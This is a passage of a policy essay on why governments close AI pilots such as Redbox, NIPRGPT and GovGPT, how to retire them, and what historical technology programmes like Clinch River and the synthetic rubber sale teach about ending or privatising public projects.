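The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's jobcentres and pays most benefits, dropped at least two tools that its annual report had presented as successful proofs of concept. A-cubed was meant to help jobcentre staff guide people into work. Aigent was meant to speed up claims for personal independence payment, a benefit for disabled people. According to Tech Monitor, The Guardian found through freedom of information requests that the department had discontinued six prototypes in all.

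Officials wrote of "frustrations and false starts" in making AI systems scalable and testing them thoroughly. The department replied that it did not expect every project to progress, which is fair, because a proof of concept shows only that the technology can do the task. The department could have been right to call Aigent a successful proof of concept and also right to drop it after considering what a national service would involve.

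Unlike Redbox, these prototypes probably had few users or none, so dropping them disrupted little. This kind of filtering is normal and cheap. In December 2024 Laura Gilbert, then director of the Incubator for AI, said that her team had tested 57 projects and taken 11, about a fifth, further into testing or scaling. Nobody can judge whether a fifth is a good rate without knowing what each project cost, but taking all 57 forward would have been a worse sign.

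A department may drop good ideas because it can't carry them out. GDS found with the AI Exemplars that a project can stall over buying or data problems however good the tool is. If Aigent failed because its answers were unreliable, the department learned something about the technology, but if the cause was the department's poor data, the next tool will fail too. The official phrases about scaling could describe either case, so they are nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to try again.

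### GovGPT and its vanishing sponsor

New Zealand's science minister, Judith Collins, launched GovGPT in September 2024 to help small and medium-sized businesses find government support. She called it a first step towards a "digital front-door" to public services. In early 2025, visitors to the site found a message that the chatbot was no longer available.

Reporters first linked the closure to funding cuts. Collins had announced that January that Callaghan Innovation, the government agency responsible for GovGPT, would be abolished. The message on the site suggested that the government would decide GovGPT's future later in the agency's wind-up. In *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT*, Interest.co.nz asked Collins about this, and she said that GovGPT was a three-month pilot that had used operational money to show what was possible. An agency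 spokesperson said that the pilot was always going to end after a few months, that the abolition was not the cause, and that the government might still revive it. The message on the site then changed.

Both accounts can be true. The pilot may have ended on schedule, and an agency that is about to disappear can't easily offer a next stage. Collins said the government's chief digital officer had finished a separate proof of concept for an assistant that searches government websites, and that officials were planning to pilot it. Work on the idea therefore continued under another sponsor. Neither Collins nor the agency said how many businesses had used GovGPT or whether its answers had helped them, which the team behind the next assistant would want to know.

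### Which closures followed a rule?

The table puts each closure beside the rule, if any, that officials had announced beforehand.

| Pilot | Main cause | What replaced it | Rule announced beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Superseded | Copilot, Gemini | None |
| Parlex, Caddy, Medguard | Partly superseded, partly a change of priorities | "Widely available platforms", for some | None |
| NIPRGPT | Superseded | GenAI.mil | Planned end in 2026, then brought forward |
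| GAMECHANGER | Moved to a general platform | GenAI.mil | None |
| New York City chatbot | Wrong answers, then a new mayor | None announced | None |
| Welfare prototypes | Could not scale | None announced | None |
| GovGPT | Time ran out as its sponsor closed | A government-wide assistant, in planning | Three months, according to the minister |

Only GovGPT and NIPRGPT had an end date, and neither had a published level of performance that would decide its future. Departments may have had unpublished criteria, and some of the welfare prototypes may have failed a private test. But when the public learns the reason only after a closure, it cannot tell whether the department was applying a criterion or making an excuse.

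An end date makes closure the default, but it doesn't show whether the pilot worked. Governments can also change the date when a more attractive option appears, as happened with NIPRGPT.

A department could easily write a rule for closing a tool when a commercial product catches up. It could commit to closing its chatbot once a commercial one does the chatbot's five most common tasks at least as well on a fixed set of test documents, is available to nearly all current users, and holds the same security approval. Commercial alternatives to Redbox might well have met these conditions by late 2025. Alternatives to Caddy might not have, and the department would then have had to say openly that it was closing Caddy to spend the money elsewhere. That can be a good reason, but the staff and charities who use a tool deserve to know whether they are getting a replacement or losing a service.

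### How to retire a pilot

Even when closing a pilot is the right decision, users can lose their work or the government can lose its records. The Air Force's handling of NIPRGPT shows most of what can go wrong.

Notice should be long enough for people to try the replacement on their own work while the old tool still runs. Three weeks over Christmas was too short for a system that 700,000 people had used. The Incubator handled Redbox better, announcing the closure in October 2025 and retiring the code in December. During the overlap, the operator can stop creating accounts, then stop new uploads, and finally make the tool read-only. People who missed the emails tend to notice at one of these stages, while they still have time to act.

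The next job is to let people take their data with them. A chatbot holds uploaded files, past conversations and sometimes saved instructions that took weeks to get right. The Air Force told staff that chat histories and shared workspaces would disappear and that files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically. It told them to export or recreate anything important that existed only in NIPRGPT, but it did not supply an export tool. If one user in ten had spent 20 minutes copying out material by hand, the total would have been about 23,000 hours, or 13 years' work for one person, which is almost certainly more than it would have taken to build an export tool.

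Agencies need to decide separately which public records to keep, because users save what is useful to them and the law may require the government to keep something else. American agencies can't destroy federal records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The Air Force took the view that memos and slides made with NIPRGPT should already be in its official files. That covers the finished documents, but someone investigating a decision may also want to see the official's prompts and the chatbot's answers. As the closure approached, the Air Force was still finalising its plan for the stored data. Agencies should settle this at launch, before users have entered anything.

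The government should delete any data it does not need to keep, including backups and copies held by suppliers. This was simple for Redbox, an AI assistant that stored users' data in Britain for 30 days, so nearly all of it would have been deleted within a month of the last chat. Even administrators could not read the data. These privacy protections mean that researchers can't learn what 6,000 civil servants used Redbox for, unless the team kept anonymous statistics.

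The Incubator had published Redbox's code while the tool was running, so anyone who had made a copy could keep using it after the closure. But published code becomes outdated when its authors stop fixing security holes and adapting it to new models. A team that closes a tool should clearly mark the code as unmaintained, remove passwords and internal addresses, and publish its tests and user research, which another department may find more useful than the software.

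Pilots often close when a contract ends. NIPRGPT closed on the day its contract ended, which avoided paying for an extension but left users to work to the supplier's schedule. The operator has to cancel model accounts, cloud storage and support separately, since a forgotten server can run up bills for years. The Incubator held one large account with each model company for all Redbox users, instead of many small ones across departments, which makes closing down simpler.

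Users need help with the replacement, starting with the tasks it can't do. The Air Force sensibly promised to look for gaps, but finding them before the shutdown would have been better. For GAMECHANGER, CDAO could have run the same few hundred searches through both systems and kept the old one open until the new one matched it. Some users may have no replacement. They are often a small group, such as staff who need a particular model or a disability feature, so an average satisfaction score will hide them.

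The last step is to publish why the pilot closed, what it cost and what the team would do differently. Murray promised to share findings through the AI Knowledge Hub, a government website of practical guidance. A useful entry would separate faults in the technology from faults in the department, because a newer model can fix only the first kind.

### Does closing a pilot waste public skill?

A government that replaces its own tool with a commercial one may lose expertise and the ability to switch models. Engineers who have run a chatbot for thousands of colleagues know which documents it handles badly, how much it costs to run and which of a supplier's promises to doubt. If they leave, the government has to rebuild this knowledge when it needs it, perhaps during a dispute with a supplier. Redbox users could choose among models from three companies. A department that moves everyone to a single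 company's assistant may give up that choice, along with some of its bargaining power.

People in the industry reply that the skill doesn't justify duplicating commercial products. Nextgov's *AI.gov* (2025), an opinion piece about a chatbot that the Trump administration planned to build, calls the project a waste of taxpayers' money and says that federal buying rules require agencies to choose commercial products. The rules favour commercial products that meet an agency's needs, so the argument depends on whether the products do. They now plainly do for drafting and summarising, and Redbox's closure is hard to fault on that ground.

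Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) gives a supplier's side of the argument in Britain and cites an MIT finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. That figure is a poor argument for buying AI from suppliers, because it describes pilots in private firms and suggests that getting value from these tools is hard whoever builds them. It also suggests that a government needs people who can tell when a product isn't working.

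The British government gives a better reply, which is that Redbox's engineers went on to build other tools and shared what they knew with the developers of GOV.UK Chat. If so, their skill moved to a service that no office software company was going to provide. Keeping good engineers on a tool that Microsoft had caught up with would have wasted their skill too. The reply is weaker for NIPRGPT because companies had worked alongside the laboratory to put the commercial tools together, so the Air Force may have had fewer people of its own to redeploy.

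The British reply holds up less well if the people involved are separated. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved DSIT. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department, while the Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI adoption across the public sector. The developers of GOV.UK Chat and the officials responsible for AI adoption in government used to share a department but now answer to different ministers.

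## Why do some state projects outlive their usefulness while others end too early?

New York City's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters showed that it gave illegal advice. Britain's technology department closed Parlex less than five months after rolling it out to the prime minister's office. Sunk costs can explain why officials keep failing projects going, but not why governments also drop projects that work. Economists who studied older and much larger American programmes traced both mistakes to politics. They argued that a project's survival depends less on its results than on who gains from it, who loses, and how well each group is organised.

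### The technology pork barrel

"Pork barrel" is American slang for public money that politicians steer to their own districts. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll with Jeffrey Banks and others, applies the idea to six federal programmes meant to bring new technology to market.

Few politicians care about such a programme at the start, when it employs a handful of researchers and any benefit is years away. More take an interest once officials begin to plan a big plant, because legislators want to keep the contracts and jobs it brings to the places they represent. Cohen and Noll argued in an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* (1983), that politicians then have reasons to rush through the research to the demonstration, and to continue after they know that the costs exceed the benefits. Politicians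 also tend, they wrote, to redefine the programme's goals so that commercial adoption matters less.

A successful project can draw complaints from firms that did not take part, which say the government is deciding which companies win, while the customers who would gain from a better product are scattered and may not know the project exists. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, concluded that government tends to abandon worthwhile projects and continue poor ones. Its portfolio would therefore end up weaker than industry's even if both started with equally good projects.

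This can roughly double the cost of each working service. In the earlier example of ten ideas, a strict gate produced three working services for £22 million, or about £7 million each. Suppose rival firms get one of those three cancelled, and the government keeps three of the seven failures open to protect local jobs. It then spends £30 million and gets two working services, at £15 million each.

Cohen assessed the six programmes in a December 1991 newspaper interview with Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. She did not call a programme a failure just because it never succeeded commercially. In her view, a demonstration provides information about whether something will work, and four programmes failed because the government did not change course after getting discouraging information.

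| Programme | What happened | Cohen's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic passenger plane | Government planned to pay up to $750 million, or 75 percent of the cost; Congress stopped it in 1971 | Failure |
| Communications satellites | A multibillion-dollar industry followed; NASA began to withdraw in 1973 | The only one worth its cost |
| Space shuttle | It flew, but paid for cost overruns with money from space science | Failure |
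| Clinch River breeder reactor | About $1.7 billion of federal money; never finished | Failure |
| Solar cells | The technology improved, but the industry was still small in 1991 | Technical success |
| Synthetic fuels from coal | About $2 billion; missed its objectives | Failure |

### Clinch River

A breeder reactor turns the common form of uranium into plutonium while it generates electricity, so it can make more fuel than it uses. In the 1960s American officials expected demand for electricity to keep growing fast and uranium to run short. The Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have 1,000 reactors by 2000, about ten times as many as it actually had. Clinch River, in Tennessee, was to be the first large demonstration plant. In 1971 the commission put the cost at about $400 million, and electricity companies promised to pay $257 million of it.

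President Richard Nixon apparently had doubts even then. Sokolski's *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (2019) describes a meeting at which Nixon asked the commission's chairman whether the breeder would be another supersonic plane. The chairman said it would not, and Nixon replied that they would go ahead anyway. Sokolski later worked against the project as a Senate aide, so he is a partisan source, but he heard this story from a Nixon adviser who was in the room.

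By 1975, Cohen said, none of the original reasons for building the reactor still held. The project lasted another eight years. President Jimmy Carter tried to stop it and vetoed a bill to fund it in 1977, but Congress kept it going. The estimated cost rose to nearly $700 million in 1972, more than $3 billion in 1981 and finally $8 billion.

Contractors across the country had a share of the work. The project's most powerful defender was Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate majority leader from 1981. According to Sokolski, most members of the House had received public works money for their districts in exchange for supporting the reactor. Cohen added that, to help pay for the reactor, officials cut smaller-scale breeder research. This may have been the worst result, since that research would have kept breeders available as an option, at much lower cost, in case uranium ran short.

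Several things broke the coalition. The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, changed sides. Sokolski says he won over its research director by pointing out that the reactor was in the home state of Baker, whom the foundation disliked. An executive at a company that built conventional reactors secretly helped the opponents because he feared the subsidies would lead to his industry being nationalised. The Energy Department showed congressional aides a film of a safety test in which concrete exploded on contact with molten sodium, the reactor's coolant. Weeks before the last vote, the Congressional Budget Office found that a rescue plan based on loan guarantees would only add to the final cost. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to stop the money.

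Sokolski naturally puts his own campaign near the centre of the story. But the economic case against the reactor had been strong since the mid-1970s, and it prevailed only after the project's supporters had begun to disagree among themselves. An article reposted in Managerial Econ's *How good is the government at "picking" new technologies?* (2011) puts the federal cost at $1.7 billion, while *Across the "Second Valley of Death"* (Hart, 2017) puts it at more than $5 billion. Inflation may explain most of the difference.

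Clinch River also shows how a project's goal can shift. By the early 1980s the Energy Department planned to borrow plutonium for the reactor, mostly from the nuclear weapons stockpile, and repay it with plutonium the reactor made, which would have turned a commercial demonstration into a military supplier. The space shuttle's goal shifted too. GAO's *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* records NASA's 1972 claim that the shuttle would cost about $5.2 billion less than disposable rockets for the same missions. Sokolski says the commercial income its backers had hoped for did not arrive, and the shuttle came to depend on military work.

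Germany had the same problem. It finished a breeder reactor of similar size at Kalkar for about 7 billion marks, never brought it into operation and abandoned it in 1991.

### The satellites NASA gave up

In the 1960s NASA showed that a satellite orbiting in time with the Earth's rotation could relay signals without ground stations having to track it across the sky. A commercial service began in 1965 with a satellite that carried 240 telephone channels. By 1977 the international system had 94 member countries, and the industry's revenues exceeded $200 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Federal Research and Development for Satellite Communications* (1977).

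In January 1973 NASA had to save money and announced that it would phase out its work on communications satellites. Its managers thought that the field was fairly mature and that companies could pay for further research. In the same list of cuts, NASA only slowed the shuttle's development.

NASA still had one advanced satellite to launch, ATS-6. From 1974 it let health workers in remote villages in Alaska, Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains send X-rays to specialists and discuss patients with them in real time. NASA then moved the satellite to serve India, as it had promised. Users asked Congress to fund the planned replacement, which would have cost $45 million to $50 million to launch and operate, but it did not. By contrast, Congress had kept funding the Clinch River reactor after its estimated cost rose by nearly $300 million in a single year.

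NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether withdrawing had been a mistake. The council's committee found that companies had kept improving ordinary telephone and television services, but none had launched an experimental satellite since NASA withdrew. Companies preferred existing markets and quick returns, and fear of breaking antitrust law discouraged them from sharing the risk. NASA had therefore withdrawn at about the right time for long-distance calls, but too early for satellite services to clinics in Alaska.

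It is less clear that rival firms pushed NASA out, as Cohen and Noll's theory would suggest. NASA said it left because money was short and the field was mature, and electronics manufacturers were among those who urged it to reconsider. The theory better fits the people who lost the service, who were few, far apart and short of money. It also fits what happened when NASA returned to the field with a satellite designed to develop technology for commercial use. *The Advanced Communications Technology Satellite*, an insider's account, describes a constant dispute over whether government should do such work at all. Companies accepted research that NASA and the military did for their own missions, even when it turned out to be commercially useful.

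Most AI pilots so far resemble the satellites more than the reactor. A chatbot creates no construction jobs in any district, and it competes with firms that can complain, as AI companies did about the Air Force's NIPRGPT. If Cohen and Noll are right, governments will tend to close such tools too readily, although closing Redbox was probably the right decision. They will find it harder to stop a publicly owned data centre or a national AI model, which brings contracts and prestige before anyone knows whether it is useful.

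### Evidence from larger samples

Six programmes are too few to prove a general rule, especially since they were large and controversial. In *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (1976), a study for the research organisation RAND, Baer, Johnson and Merrow examined 24 projects, including an artificial knee, factory-built housing, automated transit and the burning of refuse as fuel. They judged success by whether the project reduced uncertainty about the technology, whether the technology worked reliably where people first used it, and whether it then spread into general use.

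The successful projects tended to share six features:

- the technology was already well in hand;
- local participants shared the cost and risk;
- the idea had come from outside the federal government;
- an industry existed that could commercialise the result;
- everyone whose support the technology would need took part in planning and operation;
- nobody had imposed a tight timetable.

Large projects with heavy federal funding were especially likely to run into trouble. Baer and colleagues also concluded that adoption depends more on demand from users than on pressure from developers, and that demonstrations do little to overcome resistance inside organisations. The British teams that could pilot AI tools but not get departments to buy them faced a similar problem.

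These are associations in a small sample. Local partners put money into projects they expect to work, so cost-sharing may identify good projects more than it improves them.

In *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018) compiled the largest collection of cases, with 511 demonstrations in fields such as nuclear power, wind, steel and cement. They describe a dilemma in which private investors won't pay for large demonstrations but governments run them badly. Almost every project with funding data had received public money, and the median public share was 64 percent. The sample has too few purely private projects to show whether public funding makes a demonstration harder to stop. Nemet and colleagues mainly argue for running demonstrations better, by putting learning first, sharing the results widely and planning for bad markets as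 well as good ones.

Hart tested the pork-barrel claim more directly on 53 energy demonstrations that the US Energy Department began between 2009 and 2011. By June 2017, 28 had finished, 11 were still officially active and 14 had been withdrawn, so a third of those with a known outcome had ended early. Hart has a reason to want good news, because his employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, favours public spending on clean energy. But many of the largest projects were withdrawn, and under the pork-barrel theory they should have been the hardest to stop.

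One of them, FutureGen, did go much as Cohen and Noll would have expected. It was a plan to capture carbon dioxide from a coal power plant in Illinois and bury it. The Bush administration proposed it in 2003 and withdrew in 2008 as cost estimates climbed. Barack Obama, then a senator from Illinois, promised to revive it, and his administration did so with money from the 2009 economic stimulus. It ended for good in 2015, after the government and its partners had spent $120 million to $130 million of a budget that had reached $1.65 billion. Political support had revived the project, but it still cost only a fraction of what Clinch River had.

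A spending deadline largely explains the difference. Congress had required the department to spend all stimulus money by 30 September 2015. FutureGen could not be built in time, and the department decided not to ask for an extension, despite appeals from members of Congress in the region. Republicans had also won control of the House in 2010 and were reluctant to spend more. Hart warns that these conditions may not last.

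### Making projects easier to stop

**Cost-sharing** works best when the people who will use the technology pay a fixed share of its final cost. The electricity companies instead promised Clinch River a fixed sum of $257 million. That was 64 percent of the first estimate but only about 8 percent of the $3.2 billion estimate of 1981, so they had little reason to object as the cost rose. Suppliers have a stronger motive than users to keep a poor project going, because they depend more on the government's money. In Hart's sample, one user, a New York electricity company, dropped its own energy storage project when it realised that the plant would not be economical to run. For an AI pilot, this suggests asking the departments that use a tool to pay part of its real cost from their own budgets, because a nearly free trial doesn't test whether they think the tool is worth paying for.

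**Independent reviewers** can tell officials what a project's managers won't. The Energy Department's bioenergy office brings in outside experts every two years to score each project, and publishes the results. But reviewers need either power over the project or a scheduled decision to inform. Clinch River lasted for years despite critics in two congressional agencies and the White House budget office. A CMS Innovation Center pilot, by contrast, cannot expand without the chief actuary's certification. Cohen also wanted the government to organise research separately from development, because a big demonstration is most likely to take money from other work in the same budget.

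It helps to set closure rules before a project starts, when nobody has a job or a contract to defend. Several energy programmes cut projects that missed agreed milestones. Projects funded by the stimulus money also did not need a new vote in Congress every year, which protected good ones from the sudden loss of interest that the satellites had suffered. The final date stopped bad projects from continuing indefinitely.

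**Sunset clauses** end a programme or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In Washington State, auditors review a programme a year before its end date. According to JLARC, the state legislature's audit committee, they ask, among other things, whether the programme duplicates work that the private sector already does.

A sunset law can end regulation even when an industry lobbies to keep it. From 1929, Florida controlled who could enter the trucking business and what firms could charge. That regulation ended under the state's sunset law in 1980 despite vigorous lobbying by the Florida Trucking Association, according to a study in the files of the Alaska State Legislature.

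Most programmes survive, however. Colorado passed the first of these general laws for state agencies in 1976, and 35 states eventually adopted one, according to Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision*. The states had terminated 271 agencies and boards by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, or about nine per state in 12 years. The pace fell from roughly 45 a year to about 8 after 1982. These totals don't give a closure rate because they leave out how many bodies came up for review, but Ballotpedia says few agencies were closed.

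The early burst of closures looks like a one-time removal of bodies that nobody wanted to defend. Quandt and colleagues interpret their recent study of sunset laws the same way, according to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*. The study's estimate that sunset laws for agencies raised economic output per person by 27 to 60 percent is hard to believe, because closing a few boards could not plausibly have so large an effect.

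The main value of a sunset clause is probably the review it forces. In a survey by the campaign group Common Cause, two-thirds of respondents from states with sunset laws named greater efficiency and accountability as main benefits, although many of them presumably had a stake in the system. But reviews take work, and Alabama's legislature scheduled so many that it could not properly evaluate even a small percentage of its agencies. The US government could overload itself in the same way if it gave its 440 listed AI pilots the same expiry date.

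### When a deadline kills good work

The RAND researchers linked success to the absence of tight time limits, while Hart found that a time limit helped to end failing projects. Both findings can be right, because a deadline stops slow projects whether they are good or bad. FutureGen's managers had overcome many of their problems by 2014, but slow decisions at the Energy Department's own headquarters had used up much of their time. The project may have deserved to end anyway, but the deadline alone was not enough to show that.

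Two of Cohen and Noll's own cases also look better in hindsight. Researchers who re-examined the synthetic fuels programme in 2014 found that it had proved technologies that companies adopted over the following two decades. Solar cells had no large industry behind them in 1991 and are now among the cheapest sources of new electricity. The federal solar programme was only one of many causes, since other countries later achieved much of the cost reduction, but it would have failed a strict commercial test in the 1980s.

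Cohen proposed cancelling the expensive breeder reactor plant and keeping the small-scale research. An AI team can similarly close a service but keep its test documents, its evaluation data and a few of its engineers. The expiry date should also depend on how long the benefits take to appear. A short deadline suits a drafting assistant, but a one-year limit would end a tutoring system before its pupils had sat the exams needed to judge whether it had taught them anything.

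## What conditions should be met before the state hands a technology to private firms?

Even when a public operation has done its job, a government can hand it over too early, to the wrong buyer, or on terms that let the service get worse. Economists have worked out general rules for when private operation is likely to be better, and Congress has twice written handover conditions into law, for a barge line in 1928 and for the synthetic rubber industry in 1953.

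### What a contract leaves out

If a government could write a contract that covered everything, it would get the same service from a company as from its own staff. Real contracts are what economists call incomplete, because they can't specify some of what the government wants. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Oliver Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) examine the consequences of these gaps. Whoever owns the service decides the matters that the contract leaves open.

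Their model has one manager, who can spend effort in two ways. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by an amount worth *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving the service produces a gain worth *β(i)*, after costs. Neither change breaks the contract, and neither side could prove the effects of either in court.

A private owner can cut costs without the government's approval and keeps all the savings. To earn anything from a better service, the owner has to persuade the government to pay more, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, and the government can replace the manager and still keep part of the benefit of the manager's ideas. The share of that benefit the government would lose without the manager is λ, which lies between 0 and 1.

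Each manager adds effort until another £1 of it brings him exactly £1 (the marks after *b*, *c* and *β* mean the effect of a little more effort):

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | ½ λ (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | ½ λ β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner ignores the harm to quality, so he cuts costs too far. The public manager takes the harm into account, because he must bargain with a government that cares about it. But he gets at most half of any gain, so he does too little to cut costs or improve quality. Private operation is always cheaper in this model, while quality may be better or worse.

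Private operation is clearly better if cutting costs does little harm, or if there is little to cut and public staff have weak incentives to improve the service. Public operation is clearly better if the harm nearly cancels out the savings and either there is little room for improvement or public staff have nearly as much incentive to improve the service as a company would.

Hart and colleagues think rubbish collection should be private, because a contractor who hires worse staff does little damage. They also favour private weapons makers, since a government can write performance requirements and test whether a weapon meets them. But a private prison can save money by hiring fewer or less-trained guards, and it is hard to write a contract that rules out the resulting violence. Hart and colleagues consider their case against private prisons plausible but not proven.

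### An AI advice service

Suppose a company earns a fixed fee for running an AI service that answers two million questions a year about welfare benefits. The contract covers speed, opening hours and the score on a set of test questions. If the company sends long, awkward questions to a cheaper model, it saves £2 million a year and its test score stays the same, but the share of wrong answers rises from 4 to 5 percent, which is 20,000 more wrong answers a year.

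Suppose a change saves a company £2 million but leads to 20,000 more wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs claimants and the state £30 on average, the harm is £600,000 and the change is worthwhile. At £150 each, the harm is £3 million and the change is a mistake. The company would go ahead either way because it gains the £2 million. A public manager would have to ask the department, which could refuse, but he might never look for the saving because he would gain so little from it.

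The department could try to close the gap by checking accuracy itself. Specialists would need to check about 2,600 randomly chosen answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4 to 5 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At £40 each, the checks would cost about £104,000, which is easily worth paying. The department could then write the error rate into the contract, which would make private operation look much better.

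An average can hide errors in rare kinds of case, such as a disabled person moving between two benefits. If the department wanted the same assurance for each of 50 kinds of case, it would need 130,000 checks costing £5.2 million, more than twice what the company saved. A cheaper method, such as using an AI system to check the answers, might close some of this gap, but someone would then have to check that system's accuracy.

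Competition can replace checking when users can judge quality and go elsewhere. Hart and colleagues argue that this works better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. People asking an AI system about benefits often can't judge its answers either, and the same was true of the users of New York's chatbot. Civil servants using a drafting assistant are more like parents choosing a school, because they are better able to judge what they get.

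Benefit rules also change often, and each change may need something the contract does not cover. A company that controls the service can then ask for a high price. Hart and colleagues use this argument to explain why no government contracts out its foreign policy. A contract for an AI service can reduce the problem by including routine rule changes in the fee, but it cannot do the same for policies that nobody has thought of.

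These results assume that officials want the best for the public. A politician who takes bribes will tend to privatise too much, because a buyer will pay more for a business it controls than a manager will pay for a job he could lose. If he rewards supporters with public jobs, he will privatise too little. Cohen and Noll's account of American technology programmes mainly concerns the second kind of pressure, but the first is also worth guarding against, because AI companies have billions to spend on winning government business.

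### The barge line and its four conditions

In 1918 the federal government began running barges on the Mississippi, where freight traffic had almost disappeared. From 1924 the Inland Waterways Corporation, a government corporation, ran the service as Federal Barge Lines. The service was meant to show that river transport could work for customers too small to fill a barge and for inland towns whose goods had to travel part of the way by rail. Congress intended to pass it to private owners once it had shown this.

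U.S. Congress (1928) set out how long the corporation should continue. It was to run the service until:

- the rivers had channels good enough for reasonably dependable, regular traffic;
- there were adequate terminals for moving goods between boats and trains;
- railways had published joint rates, which cover a journey by both rail and water, on terms fair to both sides;
- private firms were offering common-carrier services on the rivers, or were ready and willing to. (A common carrier transports goods for the general public.)

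All four conditions concern the market around the service. Even a well-run private barge line would have failed if it had no docks or if railways refused its cargo.

Congress also barred railways and anyone connected with them from buying, presumably because a railway might buy its competitor to weaken it. The buyer had to promise a substantially similar common-carrier service and back the promise with a bond or other security. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, had to appraise the fair value, and the president had to approve the sale. The service on the Mississippi and its tributaries had to be sold as a single unit, so no buyer could take only the best routes.

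The buyer also got some protection, because it inherited the corporation's joint rates and the railways could not cancel them without the buyer's agreement or an order from the commission. The commission had to order connecting railways to offer joint routes to any barge company it certified, public or private.

### Why the sale took 25 years

The 1928 law allowed the government to sell the service but did not require it to. The secretary of war could act once he found the channels and terminals ready and the commission confirmed the joint rates. There was no deadline, and the service continued if nobody acted.

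The federal barge line was also hard to sell. It had lost money overall since 1924, partly because it was a pioneer and later because its equipment was old. In 1949 Congress voted $1 million to repair its barges, according to WorkBoat. By then private lines had grown up on the rivers and were generally financially healthy, but they concentrated on bulk cargo such as coal and oil. Some refused freight that came by rail because they lost money handling it. A buyer would have had to guarantee the kind of service that other private firms were abandoning.

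By then the pilot had arguably shown that river transport could be profitable without government help for bulk cargo, but not for small mixed loads. The commission could not find that combining barge and rail saved money, though it kept the joint rates because it thought Congress wanted them. The fourth condition did not distinguish between bulk cargo and mixed loads, so private firms could be ready and willing to run barges without wanting the work that the corporation existed to promote.

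The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, wanted government to stop competing with private business, and the barge line was its first sale, TIME's *End of an Experiment* reported. It sold for about $9 million. The buyer was a subsidiary of St. Louis Shipbuilding, which had won the bidding, according to UMSL's archive note *Federal Barge Lines Collection*. The company's owner, Herman Pott, was the country's largest builder of towboats but had never run a river freight system.

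The price was low compared with the $15 million of capital that Congress had authorised for the corporation in 1928, as would be expected for an old fleet with a history of losses and an obligation to keep serving small customers. The line was still in business in 1985, when its owner sold it with two sister companies for $39.75 million (Maritime Reporter, *Federal Barge Lines Acquired By Midland Affiliated Company*, 1985). Its survival is weak evidence that small customers kept their service, which was the reason for the bond.

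### Synthetic rubber

When Japan entered the Second World War, the United States lost its supply of natural rubber from Malaya. The government built 51 synthetic rubber plants for about $700 million, according to TIME, and hired tyre, oil and chemical companies to run them. By the early 1950s government plants were making nearly two-thirds of the rubber the country used.

U.S. Congress (1948) declared that government ownership of synthetic rubber plants should end whenever that was consistent with national security. Until Congress adopted a plan for the sale, the state had to keep enough plants to make 600,000 long tons (about 610,000 tonnes) a year of general-purpose rubber, used mainly in tyres, and 65,000 long tons of special types. President Harry Truman recommended a sale in January 1950, but the Korean War began that June.

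In a message to Congress published by the Truman Library (1952), President Truman asked to postpone the sale of the government's general-purpose synthetic rubber plants. He argued that they worked as one integrated system and that separate owners might lose some output when the country needed all of it. He thought the two plants making butyl, a rubber for inner tubes, were easier to sell. Demand for butyl exceeded their capacity, but companies were reluctant to build a rival plant while the government sold rubber at cost. A state that sells a service at cost can therefore discourage the firms it hopes will take over. The same could happen with a free government chatbot, though it did not happen with tools like Redbox.

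Congress finally authorised the sale in August 1953. The law, which is in the U.S. Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014), gave a three-member commission seven criteria:

- small businesses and other users should get a fair share of the output at fair prices;
- each buyer should be technically competent, though it need not have run a rubber plant before;
- the sales should create a free, competitive industry, with nobody in unreasonable control of it;
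- each buyer should be acting in good faith and really intend to make rubber;
- the government should receive full fair value;
- the sales should be consistent with national security;
- the plants sold should together be able to make at least 500,000 long tons a year of general-purpose rubber and 43,000 of butyl.

Every contract also had to include a national-security clause requiring the buyer, for ten years, to keep the plant or equivalent capacity promptly available for making rubber. The attorney general had to advise whether the sales broke competition law, and either house of Congress could block them within 60 days. Commission staff who had worked on the sales could not take a job with a buyer for two years.

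Unlike the barge law, the rubber law set a deadline, requiring the commission to report by the end of January 1955, and a default for unsold plants. The government would then shut any unsold plant and keep it on standby, and would need a new act of Congress to run it as a rubber plant again. The commission reported on 24 January, less than 18 months after the law passed.

### Sales and prices

The commission received 56 proposals from 35 would-be buyers. It recommended selling 689,600 tons of general-purpose capacity and 90,000 tons of butyl, well above both minimums. TIME reported that only one of the 27 plants attracted no bid. In 1955 and 1956 Congress passed separate laws to deal with three leftover plants, at Baytown, Institute and Louisville.

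It is hard to say whether the government got full fair value. The 27 plants had cost $500 million, and their book value after depreciation was $160 million. TIME reported that the asking price in 1953 was $350 million for 28 plants. The commission estimated that the prices it obtained covered about 99 percent of the plants' replacement cost, after allowing for age and obsolescence, but there was too little competition among buyers to test that estimate.

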